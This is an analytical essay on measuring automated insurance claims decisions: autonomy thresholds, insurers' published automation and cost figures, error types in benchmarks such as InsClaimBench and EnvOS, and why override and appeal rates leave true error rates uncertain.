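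Confidence thresholds are one way to limit human review in production. In Shahid and colleagues' example policy, a person fully reviews any task of high or critical importance, whatever the software's confidence. For other tasks, confidence below 0.70 leads to full review, and confidence from 0.70 up to 0.85 leads to a spot check. At 0.85 or above, the task skips review or goes into a pool for sampling. These numbers are only illustrative. Even if the scores were accurate, proposals at exactly 0.85 would be wrong 15% of the time, which is far too often for a denial. If the scores were inaccurate, the threshold would be meaningless.

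Value caps are the other common limit. Shahid and colleagues describe an agent that proposes discretionary credits to customers. A credit above one threshold needs a reviewer, and a credit above a higher threshold needs two. An insurer can combine the cap with the confidence score. If a review costs $40, the break-even rule described earlier for fraud scores gives a cap of $800 at a confidence of 0.95 and $4,000 at 0.99, though the rule leaves out the cost of wrong denials.

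Because insurers set these limits, the autonomy rate partly measures how much they allow the software to decide. An insurer that raises its cap from $500 to $1,000 will have a higher autonomy rate even if the software stays the same. Inflation has the opposite effect, because fewer claims fall under a fixed cap each year as repair costs rise.

The harder question is when to widen the software's authority. Shahid and colleagues suggest a set of conditions that all have to hold over a chosen period:

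- The software has handled a minimum number of tasks.
- It has caused no critical incidents and no policy violations.
- Override and rejection rates are below limits set for the next mode.
- The share of cases in which the software abstains is within an expected band.
- People in designated roles have signed off.

Each organization sets its own limits. The band for abstentions makes sense because an unusually low rate can mean that the software has begun making decisions without enough evidence.

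A minimum number of tasks matters because a system can pass a small check and still make many errors. If reviewers check 300 windscreen claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would process 300 claims without a mistake about one time in twenty. On 100,000 claims a year, 1% is 1,000 wrong decisions. Some errors also surface only through complaints and appeals, which take time. LUMIQ (2026), a company that sells claims software to insurers, advises them to test it against their own adjusters in shadow mode before giving it more authority, and offers a six-to-eight-week proof of concept. That is long enough to measure agreement with adjusters, but many disputes about those claims would still be open when it ended.

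A limit on the override rate can give misleading results if the insurer applies it to all claims together. Suppose the insurer promotes software when its override rate is below 6%. The software in the example above qualifies at 5.6%, although it gets one in five hard claims wrong. Once the insurer lets the easy claims skip review, the override rate on the remaining claims is 20%, so the software fails the same limit and is demoted even though it hasn't changed. The insurer can avoid this by testing each type of claim separately. The easy claims then pass at 2%, and the hard ones stay under full review.

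CHAP provides commands for demoting an agent by pausing it, rolling it back to an earlier state or setting a ceiling on the mode it may run in. The organization again decides when to use them. An insurer has good reason to make demotion quicker than promotion, because a mistaken demotion takes up some staff time, while an agent promoted by mistake keeps making wrong decisions until somebody notices.

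### Figures from insurers and their suppliers

Most published autonomy figures are hard to use. Hill and colleagues report that Naked Insurance in South Africa completes about 60% of claims from end to end with the help of chatbots, and that the French software company Shift Technology achieves 97% straight-through automation. They don't say which claims either percentage covers, or give an error rate. Shift serves more than 100 insurers, and it isn't clear whether the 97% describes all of them, one of them, or one kind of claim at one of them.

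LUMIQ's release cites benchmarks from Amazon's cloud business that put straight-through processing at around 30% "for simple claims", and adds that results vary with the line of business and the mix of claims. If simple claims were 60% of an insurer's volume and no other claims went through automatically, that rate would mean 18% of all claims were processed automatically. The gap between 18% and 97% probably reflects what each company counted more than the quality of the software.

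Many companies publish processing speed instead of autonomy rates. Speed doesn't measure autonomy, because an adjuster can decide a well-organized file in minutes, while a fully automated claim can wait three days for a bank transfer. PYMNTS reported faster processing at Allianz Partners, but people still made the decisions, so the autonomy rate could still have been zero. Hill and colleagues give a median turnaround as low as four hours for Turaco, a Kenyan seller of small health and life policies.

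Digit Insurance (2026), an Indian insurer, reports that some of its processing times improved and others got worse. Between April and September 2026, it took 25.1 minutes on average to approve requests for cashless hospital treatment (where the insurer pays the hospital directly), down from 26.9 minutes a year earlier. The average time to authorize a vehicle repair rose from 14 hours 44 minutes to 17 hours 39 minutes, and the time to clear a patient to leave hospital rose from 52.5 minutes to 63.6. The number of claims it settled grew by 32%, to over 620,000, which may explain the delays. The release doesn't give the share of claims that software decided, and readers can't work it out from the times, because either a backlog among human staff or a change in the software could produce the same averages.

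### Lemonade, 2021 to 2026

Lemonade, a New York company founded in 2015, sells renters, home, pet, car and life insurance. It tells investors that automation is a central advantage, so it publishes more relevant numbers, though the longest-running ones measure cost.

Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that handling a pet insurance claim cost $44 in 2021, $34 in 2022, $25 in 2023, $19 in 2024 and $14 in 2025. The cost fell by 68% over four years, or 23% to 26% each year. The company calls the result "a clear testament to the growing impact of AI across claims and operations". The letter's chart does not define the cost, so it is unclear whether it includes the software, the managers or the outside vets and investigators.

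A cost series like this one is consistent with very different changes in autonomy. Suppose a claim handled by a person costs $50 and an automated one costs $2. An average of $44 then implies that 12.5% of claims are automated, and an average of $14 implies 75%. But the average would also fall from $44 to $14 if autonomy stayed at 12.5% and better tools let employees finish each claim faster, cutting the cost of a human-handled claim from $50 to about $16. Growth may also have lowered the average, because premiums for Lemonade's pet business rose by more than half in each of the last two years, spreading any fixed costs over more claims. The average fell at an even pace, with no visibly sharper drop in the years when insurers began to adopt large language models, which suggests that many small gains added up.

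Lemonade's broader cost measure is its loss adjustment expense ratio. Daniel Schreiber, the chief executive, defines it in *Why Incumbents Won't Catch Up* (2026) as the cost of handling claims divided by gross earned premium, and in March 2026 he put it at 6%. Lemonade (2026) reports a record low of 5% for the second quarter of 2026. In AllMind's transcript, *Q2 2026 Lemonade Inc Earnings Call* (2026), the company's president, Shai Wininger, compared this with an industry average of around 9% and said the ratio had reached a record low in every product line. The claim about every line matters because a shift from expensive lines to cheaper ones could lower only the company-wide ratio.

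The ratio can still fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Its denominator is premium, so if an insurer spends $6 on claims handling for every $100 of premium and then raises its prices by 20%, it spends $6 for every $120, and the ratio falls from 6% to 5% with no change in how claims are handled. Lemonade's premium per customer rose 7% in 2025, perhaps partly because customers bought more cover. Fewer claims per policy would also lower the ratio, and the company's gross loss ratio, the share of premium that goes on claims, fell from 73% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. Because of rounding, a move from 6% to 5% could be a change of almost two points or hardly any.

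Schreiber anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that one measure could reflect product mix, the market cycle or cost-cutting, but argues that these can't explain three measures improving together. The three are the expense ratio, growth in customers relative to staff, and gross profit per customer and per marketing dollar. Lemonade's customer numbers grew by roughly 65% between 2022 and 2025 while its headcount fell, which higher prices can't explain. But higher prices can explain the other two improvements, because they raise profit per customer and lower the expense ratio, so the three measures are less independent than his argument requires. He also notes that insurers define the measures differently, so Lemonade's trend is better evidence than its lead over the 9% average.

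*Lemonade Throws Down the Gauntlet*, a reply from Insurance Thought Leadership, objects that these are measures of overhead. Overhead takes perhaps 20% of each premium dollar and claims take over 60%, so an insurer can process claims cheaply and still lose money by insuring bad risks. The reply puts Lemonade's fourth-quarter combined ratio at 139, meaning claims and expenses came to $1.39 per dollar of premium. Measures of overhead also don't reveal wrong denials. An insurer that refused valid claims would pay out less, and its expense ratio would look excellent if the refusals took little staff time.

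Summaries of Lemonade's presentations by the financial data company Quartr, which warns that its AI can make mistakes, give figures closer to an autonomy rate. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* (2026) reports that in February 2026 over 50% of claims were automated and over 50% were paid instantly. Its *Lemonade Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) reports that claims automation was "nearing 70%" by the company's investor day on November 17. Neither summary defines "automated", which could mean that no person made a decision or that software did most of the steps, and the total could include or leave out denials. The November summary also gives 80% for customer service interactions, which is a separate measure from the share of claims automated.

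If both percentages are right and use the same definition, the increase is probably too large to come from a change in the mix of claims alone. Pet insurance grew from about 30% of Lemonade's premiums to about 35% during 2025, and pet claims are frequent and often small. If the software settled 80% of pet claims and 30% of the rest, with no change to the software or its limits, pet claims would have to grow from 40% to 80% of all claims in nine months to raise the overall rate from 50% to 70%. Car insurance, where claims tend to be more complicated, was also growing faster than the company overall, which would have lowered the rate.

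The expense ratio fell proportionally less than the share of claims handled by people. As automation rose from 50% to 70%, that share fell by two-fifths, from 50% to 30%. If the newly automated claims had cost as much to handle, on average, as the remaining ones, and people had accounted for nearly all the cost, the expense ratio would have dropped from 6% to below 4%. It was 5% in the second quarter and still 5% at the investor day. The figures are too rough to support a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with the newly automated claims being mainly quick ones, as in the earlier example where 80% of claims took a third of the reviewers' time.

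Outside auditors would not normally check any of these automation shares or the cost per pet claim, because an audit covers a company's financial statements. The expense ratio is easier to verify, since Schreiber says anyone can calculate it from public filings. But auditors give US-listed companies a full opinion only on their annual accounts, so the 5% figure for a single quarter is unaudited. The ratio is also only a proxy for autonomy.

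As evidence of quality, Schreiber cites the confirmed complaints that Texas regulators publish. Lemonade's rate per policy is well below that of the largest insurers, and he concludes that lower costs have not made the service worse. However, customers have less to dispute in a small claim, such as a stolen bicycle, than in a large one, such as a house fire, so a company that sells many small policies could have a low complaint rate whatever the quality of its service. Complaint rates, like appeal rates, also leave out wrong denials that nobody contests.

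The November summary of Lemonade's investor day also gives an accuracy figure, which rarely appears alongside an automation share. Lemonade tested a claims agent on historical claims and found it 98% accurate, against a human baseline of 95%. The meaning of these figures depends on how Lemonade judged correctness. If the standard had been the adjusters' original decisions, those adjusters would have scored 100%. Lemonade may have had senior staff decide the old claims again, or the 95% may be how often a second adjuster agrees with the first. In the second case, the 98% would measure how closely the agent matched past decisions, and past mistakes would count as correct.

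The two percentages may also describe different claims, since the 70% refers to current operations and the 98% to a test on old files. If the test included only simple claims, it doesn't show how accurate the system is on hard ones. If it included all claims, the 2% error rate is an average, and the rate on hard claims could be much higher. A single accuracy figure also counts a $20 overpayment the same as the refusal of a valid $5,000 claim.

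## Where automated claims decisions go wrong

An insurer cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which step of a decision failed. It needs to know because a misread invoice and a misread policy exclusion require different fixes, and a reviewer who would catch one may miss the other.

### Six kinds of error

Some errors begin with a misread document. For example, if a crease hides the last digit in a pet owner's photograph of a $1,850 vet's bill, the software may read $185. The payment will then be far too small, even if every later step is correct.

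In an eligibility error, the software gets the facts about the policy or the claimant wrong. Suppose a driver pays a late premium within her grace period and has an accident the next day. The payment hasn't yet reached the policy database, so the software treats the policy as lapsed and denies the claim.

The software can also misidentify the cause of a loss. For example, a homeowner may find her basement under water after a storm because a pipe burst. Her policy covers burst pipes but excludes floods, and the software classifies the loss as a flood because of the storm.

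Software can also get the facts of a claim right but misapply an exclusion in the policy. For example, a travel policy may exclude skiing injuries unless the customer bought winter sports cover. The software correctly finds that the customer broke his leg skiing, but applies the exclusion without checking whether he bought that cover.

When claims software pays the wrong amount, it has often done the right calculations in the wrong order. Suppose a storm does $9,000 of damage to a roof, the deductible is $1,000 and the policy limit is $7,500. If the policy subtracts the deductible from the loss before applying the limit, the insurer owes $7,500. Software that applies the limit first and then subtracts the deductible pays $6,500.

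Finally, the software may use outdated policy wording. For example, a customer renews on July 1, and the new policy raises the limit for stolen bicycles from $500 to $1,000. Her bicycle is stolen on July 3, but the software retrieves last year's document and pays $500. Always using the newest wording would also cause errors, because the old limit would normally apply if the theft had happened in June.

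Different errors can look the same to a reviewer. If the software misread the date of the theft as June 3, it would choose the old policy, which is correct for that date, and pay the same wrong $500. An insurer that wants useful error counts should therefore classify each mistake by the earliest wrong step. It can find that step only if it kept the documents and policy version the software used.

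### What insurers' own records show

Auditors inside insurance companies sort mistakes in a similar way, but published counts by type are hard to find. *Data Mining to Predict and Prevent Errors in Health Insurance Claims Processing* (Kumar, Ghani and Mei, 2010) is the nearest equivalent. It studied claims at a large US health insurer that needed rework, meaning the insurer had paid too much or too little and had to process the claim again. Kumar, Ghani and Mei, who worked at the consulting firm Accenture, estimated from discussions with the industry that 2% to 5% of randomly audited claims need rework. This is not an error rate for software, because software priced only some of the claims and employees priced the others.

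The insurer supplied 3.5 million claims from two years, and auditors had already examined 121,000 of them. About 40% of the audited claims needed rework, far above the usual 2% to 5%. Most of the known errors were found through disputes raised by doctors and hospitals, typically about underpayment, and through the insurer's efforts to recover overpayments. Neither source would include wrong denials that patients accepted.

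Auditors who found an error chose its category from a list of about 50. Kumar and colleagues tried to train a model to predict the category, but it did worse than a simpler model that predicted only whether a claim needed rework, and their main results are about predicting rework. When auditors checked a small sample of the claims that the simpler model ranked as most suspicious, 65% needed rework, compared with 5% to 10% for the methods insurers were using. The auditors spent three person-days on the sample, which at 20 minutes to an hour per claim would be only about 24 to 72 claims.

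In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026) analyzed 678,881 lines from medical bills sent to one US payer between 2017 and 2024. The payer denied 31.9% of the lines, and 67 reason codes covered 98.8% of those denials. The codes give the payer's reasons but don't show whether the denials were correct, so a model trained on them would learn to predict the payer's wrong denials along with its correct ones.

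### How InsClaimBench builds its answers

The most detailed evidence on types of error comes from an artificial test. *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University in China, contains 3,780 text-only claim files for motor, property, critical illness and medical insurance. The researchers built the files to fit known answers, so they can check each step of a decision as well as its result.

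Claims experts and language models first broke policy terms, insurance law and expert knowledge into rules that are either true or false for a given claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote short scenarios, each of which made one rule true or false, and combined them into complete files. Formulas written by experts turn the rule answers into three intermediate judgments, which the paper calls modules:

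- Contract and claim eligibility: whether the policy and the claimant meet the requirements for a claim.
- Event and causation: what happened and what caused it.
- Coverage and exclusions: whether the policy covers the loss once exclusions and their exceptions are taken into account.

The claim is payable only if all three are true. The paper works through one medical claim in full. In that example, the module for event and causation is

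*r*₄ and *r*₅ and (not *r*₆ or *r*₇ or *r*₈)

Here *r*₄ means that a covered medical event occurred, and *r*₅ that the expenses were related to it, reasonable and necessary. *r*₆ means that the event fell within the policy's waiting period, which rules out coverage unless the event was an accident (*r*₇) or the policy waives the waiting period (*r*₈). A claim for a wrist broken in an accident during the waiting period passes because *r*₇ is true, but software that stopped at *r*₆ would deny it.

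An exclusion blocks payment only if the facts it describes are present and three further conditions hold: those facts have the required connection to the loss, the exclusion is legally effective, and no exception restores the cover.

The medical bill in the example is 24,000 yuan. The policy excludes 2,000 of this, and other compensation has already covered 10,000. Of the remaining 12,000 yuan, the policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. If the software failed to subtract the other compensation, it would pay 17,000 yuan unless a policy limit capped the payment.

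The files form 375 families, each with a base case and variants. In each variant, the generator changed the facts behind a chosen rule and left unrelated facts alone. Comparing a variant with its base case shows whether a model changes the judgments it should and keeps the others.

### From single rules to whole claims

The test covered six models. Each model answered the rules, the modules and the payout decision in separate requests, so it made the payout decision without access to its own rule answers. An amount counted as correct if it was within one yuan or 0.01% of the reference, whichever was larger.

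| Model | Payout decision correct | Decision and amount correct | Single rules correct | All rules in a case correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 80.05% | 69.72% | 95.48% | 36.90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 79.29% | 73.15% | 94.58% | 31.96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.46% | 69.21% | 87.13% | 26.51% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash (Alibaba) | 76.64% | 64.88% | 91.85% | 26.43% |
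| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 80.19% | 64.26% | 89.31% | 14.68% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 74.23% | 47.54% | 91.48% | 15.03% |

The models differ much less on whether to pay a claim than on how much to pay. Qwen3.5-27B was only six percentage points behind the leader on payout decisions, but it got the amount wrong in more than a third of the cases it decided correctly. Every model did worst on medical claims. Kimi K2.6, for example, decided 87% of motor claims correctly but only 70% of medical ones. The scores don't show how many of the errors were wrong denials.

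The drop from single rules to whole cases is largely a matter of arithmetic. The test has 86,656 rule judgments, or about 23 per case. If a model gets each rule right 95.48% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 23 right with probability

0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

That is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.90%. By the same arithmetic, a model would have to apply 99.5% of individual rules correctly to get every rule right in nine cases out of ten.

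The assumption that errors are independent fits some of the other models badly. Under that assumption, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would get every rule right in 4% of cases, but it did so in over 26%. Its errors must be concentrated in some cases, leaving more of the others free of errors. Kimi K2.6 was more accurate on single rules but made at least one mistake in 85% of cases, compared with 73% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A reviewer would therefore have to correct more cases for Kimi K2.6, even though it made fewer errors in total.

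Some errors also recur on the same rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's most frequent mistake was on a property rule about whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion. It got this rule wrong in 44% of property cases, or about 550 times, which accounts for one in seven of all its rule errors. An insurer that noticed such a pattern could have employees decide that question on every property claim.

### The module that fails most often

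All six models were least accurate on the event and causation module, scoring between 70% and 76%. But for five of the six, errors in this module had the weakest link to a wrong payout decision. When GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged event and causation, its payout decision was also wrong 42% of the time, compared with 63% when it misjudged eligibility and 59% when it misjudged coverage and exclusions.

An error in one module can be harmless because the claim fails for another reason. If a policy lapsed before a fire, the insurer should deny the claim whatever started the fire. But this could happen with an error in any module, so it doesn't explain why the event and causation module stands out.

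How the researchers divided the modules may partly explain the errors. In the worked example, the waiting period belongs to the event and causation module. A model without the rule texts could reasonably classify it under coverage instead, and would then get the module wrong even if it interpreted the claim and decided the payout correctly.

A single eligibility error is a stronger sign of a wrong payout decision than a single error on event and causation, but event and causation errors are more common and accompany more wrong decisions in total. GPT-5.6 Sol made 1,006 errors on event and causation, and about 425 of those cases also had a wrong payout decision. Its 281 eligibility errors came with about 176 wrong decisions, and its 315 errors on coverage and exclusions came with about 186. Fixing the event and causation errors might not correct the payout decisions, because the models decided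 the payout in a separate request.

### Correct payments with wrong reasons

In *InsClaimBench*, models made the correct payout decision but gave at least one wrong rule answer in 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Such cases made up 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct payout decisions. The rule answers and payout decisions were only loosely connected. GPT-5.6 Sol made the correct payout decision 86% of the time when all its rule answers were right and 76% of the time when at least one was wrong.

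A reviewer who checks only the decision to pay or deny would find no error in any of these cases. Some of the wrong answers would do no harm, but others could appear in a denial letter. A claimant whose policy had lapsed might spend weeks contesting an exclusion that the letter cited by mistake, and still lose. The same mistake could also cause a wrongful denial on another claim, if there is no other valid reason to deny it.

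The variants show this more directly. Suppose a claim fails both because the policy had lapsed and because the cause of loss was not covered. If the facts change so that the cause is covered, the judgment on event and causation should change, but the payment should stay at zero. The researchers selected pairs in which a module should change, the amount should not, and the model got both amounts right. Depending on the model, it was wrong about a module that should have changed in 27% to 68% of these pairs. Each percentage is based on only 111 to 147 pairs, and the pairs differ between models, so the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the models.

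Changed facts caused errors more generally. When a model had judged a module correctly in the base case and the variant called for the opposite answer, it got the variant wrong 29% to 40% of the time. Payment amounts were more reliable, but even when a model had the original amount right and judged every changed rule correctly, it got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of pairs. The models processed each file without seeing their earlier answer, so these errors came from failing to give the altered fact its proper effect. An adjuster who adds a late repair report to a file and runs the software again could have the same problem.

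### How the experts scored, and what the test leaves out

Four claims experts, working in two pairs, reviewed about 10% of the families without seeing the reference answers. On average, they were right on 93.99% of single rules, 96.79% of payout decisions and 96.32% of amounts. By module, they scored 93.47% on eligibility, 97.61% on event and causation, and 95.13% on coverage and exclusions.

The two experts in each pair gave the same answer about 91% of the time, so they disagreed on about one judgment in eleven. If the experts in the first pair had answered at random, each saying "true" as often as they actually did, they would still have agreed on about 52% of judgments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives (91.5 − 52.4) ÷ (100 − 52.4), or 0.82. Kappa was 0.81 for the second pair, and both values are high.

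GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than the experts on single rules and much worse on payouts. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had the rule texts and the calculation rules for each case, while the models had to decide payouts without the rule texts.

The paper also reports that the experts got every rule right in 92.46% of cases, which is hard to believe. All their rule errors would then fall in the remaining 7.54%, averaging about 18 wrong answers out of 23 per case, and ordinary slips would be more spread out. The experts may have misunderstood a few files completely, or the researchers may have calculated the scores for whole cases and individual rules on different bases.

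GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the cases and was also tested on them, which could have given it an advantage. *InsClaimBench* checked for this by also generating cases with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across 24 comparisons, payout accuracy changed by at most 1.09 percentage points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. An advantage therefore seems unlikely, but both sets of cases came from language models and may be tidier than real files, which have missing pages and witnesses who contradict each other. *InsClaimBench* acknowledges this limit.

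The human check supports the match between the files and the reference answers, but it doesn't establish that a court or regulator would decide the claims the same way. Most of the rules and formulas are proprietary, so outsiders can fully check only the published example. The test also includes no results from a working claims department, where ordinary code might do the arithmetic and an adjuster might ask for a missing document. Three of the six models are "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give to faster and cheaper models. An insurer's error rates could be well above or below those in the test.

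### When the policy changes before approval

*InsClaimBench* keeps the policy rules fixed within each family, so it can't show what happens when software relies on an old version of a policy. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvOS*, with agents working in a simulated claims portal. The agent had to approve either the amount claimed minus the deductible or the reimbursement limit in the policy record at the time of approval, whichever was smaller. After the agent had opened the policy record, the portal changed the limit without telling it. In one version of the test the agent got no further information, and in the other the portal showed the current policy record again just before approval.

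In one instance, the claim was for 4,006.22 and the deductible was 75, which left 3,931.22. The limit rose from 1,400 to 3,575, so the correct payment was 3,575. An agent that relied on the limit it had read earlier would pay 1,400.

Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, completed 1 of 10 instances correctly without the extra display and 9 of 10 with it. In all nine failures without the display, it applied the old limit. Five of those mistakes underpaid the claimant, by 375 to 2,175, and four overpaid. The one failure with the display had the right amount but a badly formatted final report.

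The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the jump from one to nine suggests. The result changed in eight of the ten pairs, always in favor of the display. If the display made no difference, the chance of all eight changes going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.008. That passes the test the researchers registered in advance. But the paper contains 12 such tests, and correcting for all of them raises the figure to 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is open to argument too, because the researchers settled on that set of 12 only after seeing the claims results. The improvement is plausible but needs repeating, since there were only ten instances and one run of each version.

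A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, benefited less from the display. It succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts without it and 5 of 10 with it, a difference that Kadu and colleagues do not count as a demonstrated effect (p = 0.0625). In the five failures with the display, the model used up its 40 permitted actions before approving anything, so it made no wrong payment. In practice, such a claim would be late and someone would have to finish it.

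Claude Opus 5 got all ten right in both versions. Without the display, it rechecked the policy record after the change in every run, while Sonnet 5 did so only once. The instructions may have helped, because they told the agent to use the limit "as it stands when you approve". In a separate test on booking clinic appointments, a session's location changed partway through and the instructions gave no such hint. Opus 5 failed all 16 instances. A reminder with a link to the original record raised its score to only 2 of 16, while showing the new location directly raised it to 15. The difference between the two remained significant after correction for all 12 tests.

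For claims, this suggests showing the relevant policy terms to the agent or human reviewer instead of asking them to check. The insurer still has to choose the right version to show. In the simulated portal, the latest limit was always correct, but in the bicycle example, a reviewer shown the newest policy would pay $1,000 for a June theft that the old policy capped at $500.

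## What overrides and appeals show about the error rate

*InsClaimBench* has an answer key, but an insurer has none for its real claims. The insurer can measure how often adjusters change the software's proposals and how often claimants win appeals, but either rate can be low when errors are common and high when they are rare.

### What an override rate leaves open

Three quantities determine the override rate *o*. The error rate *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong. The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer notices and changes, and *f* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer changes anyway. Together they give

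*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the software makes 10,000 proposals and 500 are wrong. Reviewers override 300 of the wrong proposals (60%) and 95 of the 9,500 correct ones (1%). The override rate is 3.95%, and nearly a quarter of the overrides replace a correct proposal with a wrong decision. If reviewers properly correct every error they catch, 295 wrong decisions remain (200 they missed and 95 they introduced).

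An insurer can't calculate the error rate *e* from the override rate *o* alone. Even if reviewers never change a correct proposal, so that *f* is zero, an override rate of 2% could mean that 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch every error, or that 20% are wrong and reviewers catch a tenth of them. Reviewers override 200 of 10,000 proposals in both cases, but in the second, 1,800 wrong decisions go out to claimants.

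If *f* is above zero, the override rate doesn't even set a minimum for the error rate, because reviewers might change 2% of the proposals of software that is always right. Solving the identity for the error rate gives

*e* = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

so the insurer needs *d* and *f* from somewhere else. When the two are equal, reviewers change right and wrong proposals equally often and the formula divides by zero. Their overrides then carry no information about errors.

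Trends in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose *f* is zero and the override rate falls from 4% to 2% after an update. The error rate may have fallen from 5% to 2.5% while reviewers kept catching 80% of errors. Or it may have stayed at 5% while reviewers, now busier or more trusting, went from catching 80% of errors to catching 40%. An insurer that gives software more authority once overrides fall below a limit would do so in both cases.

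### The trial at If

The identity covers only proposals that a person reviews. The insurer does not learn the correct answer for other claims, a problem known as selective labels. A trial at If, a Nordic insurer, shows how much this can hide.

*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial at If, where three of the paper's four authors work. Handlers had always searched claims by hand for "claim parts", which are elements that need special treatment. If keeps the business name for these elements confidential. In September 2024 the company added OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, to look for them in the claim descriptions and the handlers' notes. For five months the handlers worked as before while the model checked the same 3,743 claims, all in one line of business. Specialist investigators then decided which flags to pursue.

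| Flagged by | Flags | Investigators opened a case | No case opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 68 | 21 | 47 |
| Model | 1,034 | 23 | 1,011 |

Investigators opened 26 cases in all. Both the handlers and the model had flagged 18 of them, the model alone 5, and the handlers alone 3.

On those 26 cases the model looks slightly better, finding 23 to the handlers' 21. But the 26 are a poor sample of the flags. Investigators picked the claims they considered most important and were too few to take on many more. They opened a case on 31% of the handlers' flags but on only about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 claims that only the model flagged. They also opened some cases on a handler's report before the model had scanned the claim. Khayatbashi and colleagues count these as found by the model if it flagged the claim later, which is reasonable, but these claims are in the sample because a handler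 noticed them.

Nobody knows how many of the model's other 1,011 flags were correct. The model was right 2% of the time if only the 26 investigated flags were correct, and 100% of the time if all the others were too. Even those 26 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the company counts a part of a claim as correctly flagged once an investigator opens a case, whatever the investigation later finds.

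It is also unknown how many of the claims that neither the handlers nor the model flagged, at least 2,659 of them, should have been flagged. A method used to count wildlife would estimate how many claim parts both missed by multiplying the two counts of parts that only one of them found, then dividing by the number that both found. The result is less than one (5 × 3 ÷ 18). This estimate is reliable only if the handlers and the model missed things independently and the investigators checked a fair sample of flags, and neither is likely. The handlers wrote the notes that the model read, so both could miss a detail that the handlers left out.

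### A 70% baseline and 68 flags

An internal analysis at If had found that handlers identify 70% of real claim parts, and the project used this as the standard for the model to beat. That figure is hard to reconcile with the trial results. If the handlers' 68 flags were all real and made up 70% of the total, there were about 97 real claim parts, or 2.6% of claims, and at least 937 of the model's 1,034 flags were false. But the company's experts told the researchers that the handlers' flag rate of 1.8% was too low and that the model's rate of 27.6% was about what they expected. If the model's flags were all real, the handlers found less than 7% of them.

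The 70% baseline and the experts' expectation can't both be right for these five months. The baseline may come from a different set of claims, or handlers may recognize many claim parts and report only those they think an investigator will take. Either would make the baseline a weak standard for judging the model.

Before the launch, the team tested the model on claims that investigators had labeled by hand. In English, its fifth version found 81% of the real claim parts (its recall), and 81% of its flags were correct. The test set was probably small. All ten published results, for five versions in two languages, fit a set of 70 claims, 36 with a claim part and 34 without, though a larger set in the same proportions would fit as well. With 70 claims, 81% recall means 29 out of 36, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. The lead over the handlers' 70% could be due to chance, particularly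 as 81% was the best of the ten results. The same version scored 69% in Finnish.

The team had also balanced the set, so about half its claims contained a claim part. In ordinary work the share is lower, and false alarms make up more of the flags. The override identity has the same form here, with real claim parts in place of errors. On the assumed test set, the model wrongly flagged 7 of 34 ordinary claims, or 20.6%. If it performed the same way in production, the true share of claims with a claim part, *p*, satisfies

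0.276 = 0.806*p* + 0.206(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 12%. That would mean about 440 real claim parts, with about a third of the model's flags correct and the handlers finding at most 15%. But this estimate is fragile. If the model's false-alarm rate was 27% instead of 20.6%, which a sample of 34 can't rule out, *p* drops to about 1%.

Khayatbashi and colleagues report that the process "has scaled 1420%", which refers to the increase in flags from 68 to 1,034. There were 26 investigations, only five more than the handlers' flags alone produced, and they acknowledge that the shortage of investigators had become the new bottleneck. The insurer, If, planned to add capacity and extend the model to other lines of business.

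Adding investigators would reveal little about the other flags if they kept choosing the most promising ones. Checking a random sample of 100 of the model's uninvestigated flags would show roughly how often the model is right. If 30 proved real, the best estimate would be about 300 of the 1,011. A second random sample, from claims that nobody flagged, would show how much both had missed.

### What a reversal rate leaves open

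Appeals also cover only some decisions, but here claimants choose which ones. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Claimants appeal 100, and the insurer overturns 80, so the reversal rate is 80%. If every appeal reached the right result, 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nothing is known about the other 900. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

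Real figures narrow this range very little. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of these denials and at least partly won 80.7% of the appeals. By the same reasoning, between 9% and 98% of the denials were wrong. For denied payment claims on HealthCare.gov, where claimants appeal about three in a thousand, the range is about 0.1% to 99.8%.

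The newest figures cover 2025, the first year for which federal rules required insurers in several programs to post their prior authorization statistics. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects them for the largest insurers and finds that appeals overturned 67% of contested denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov.

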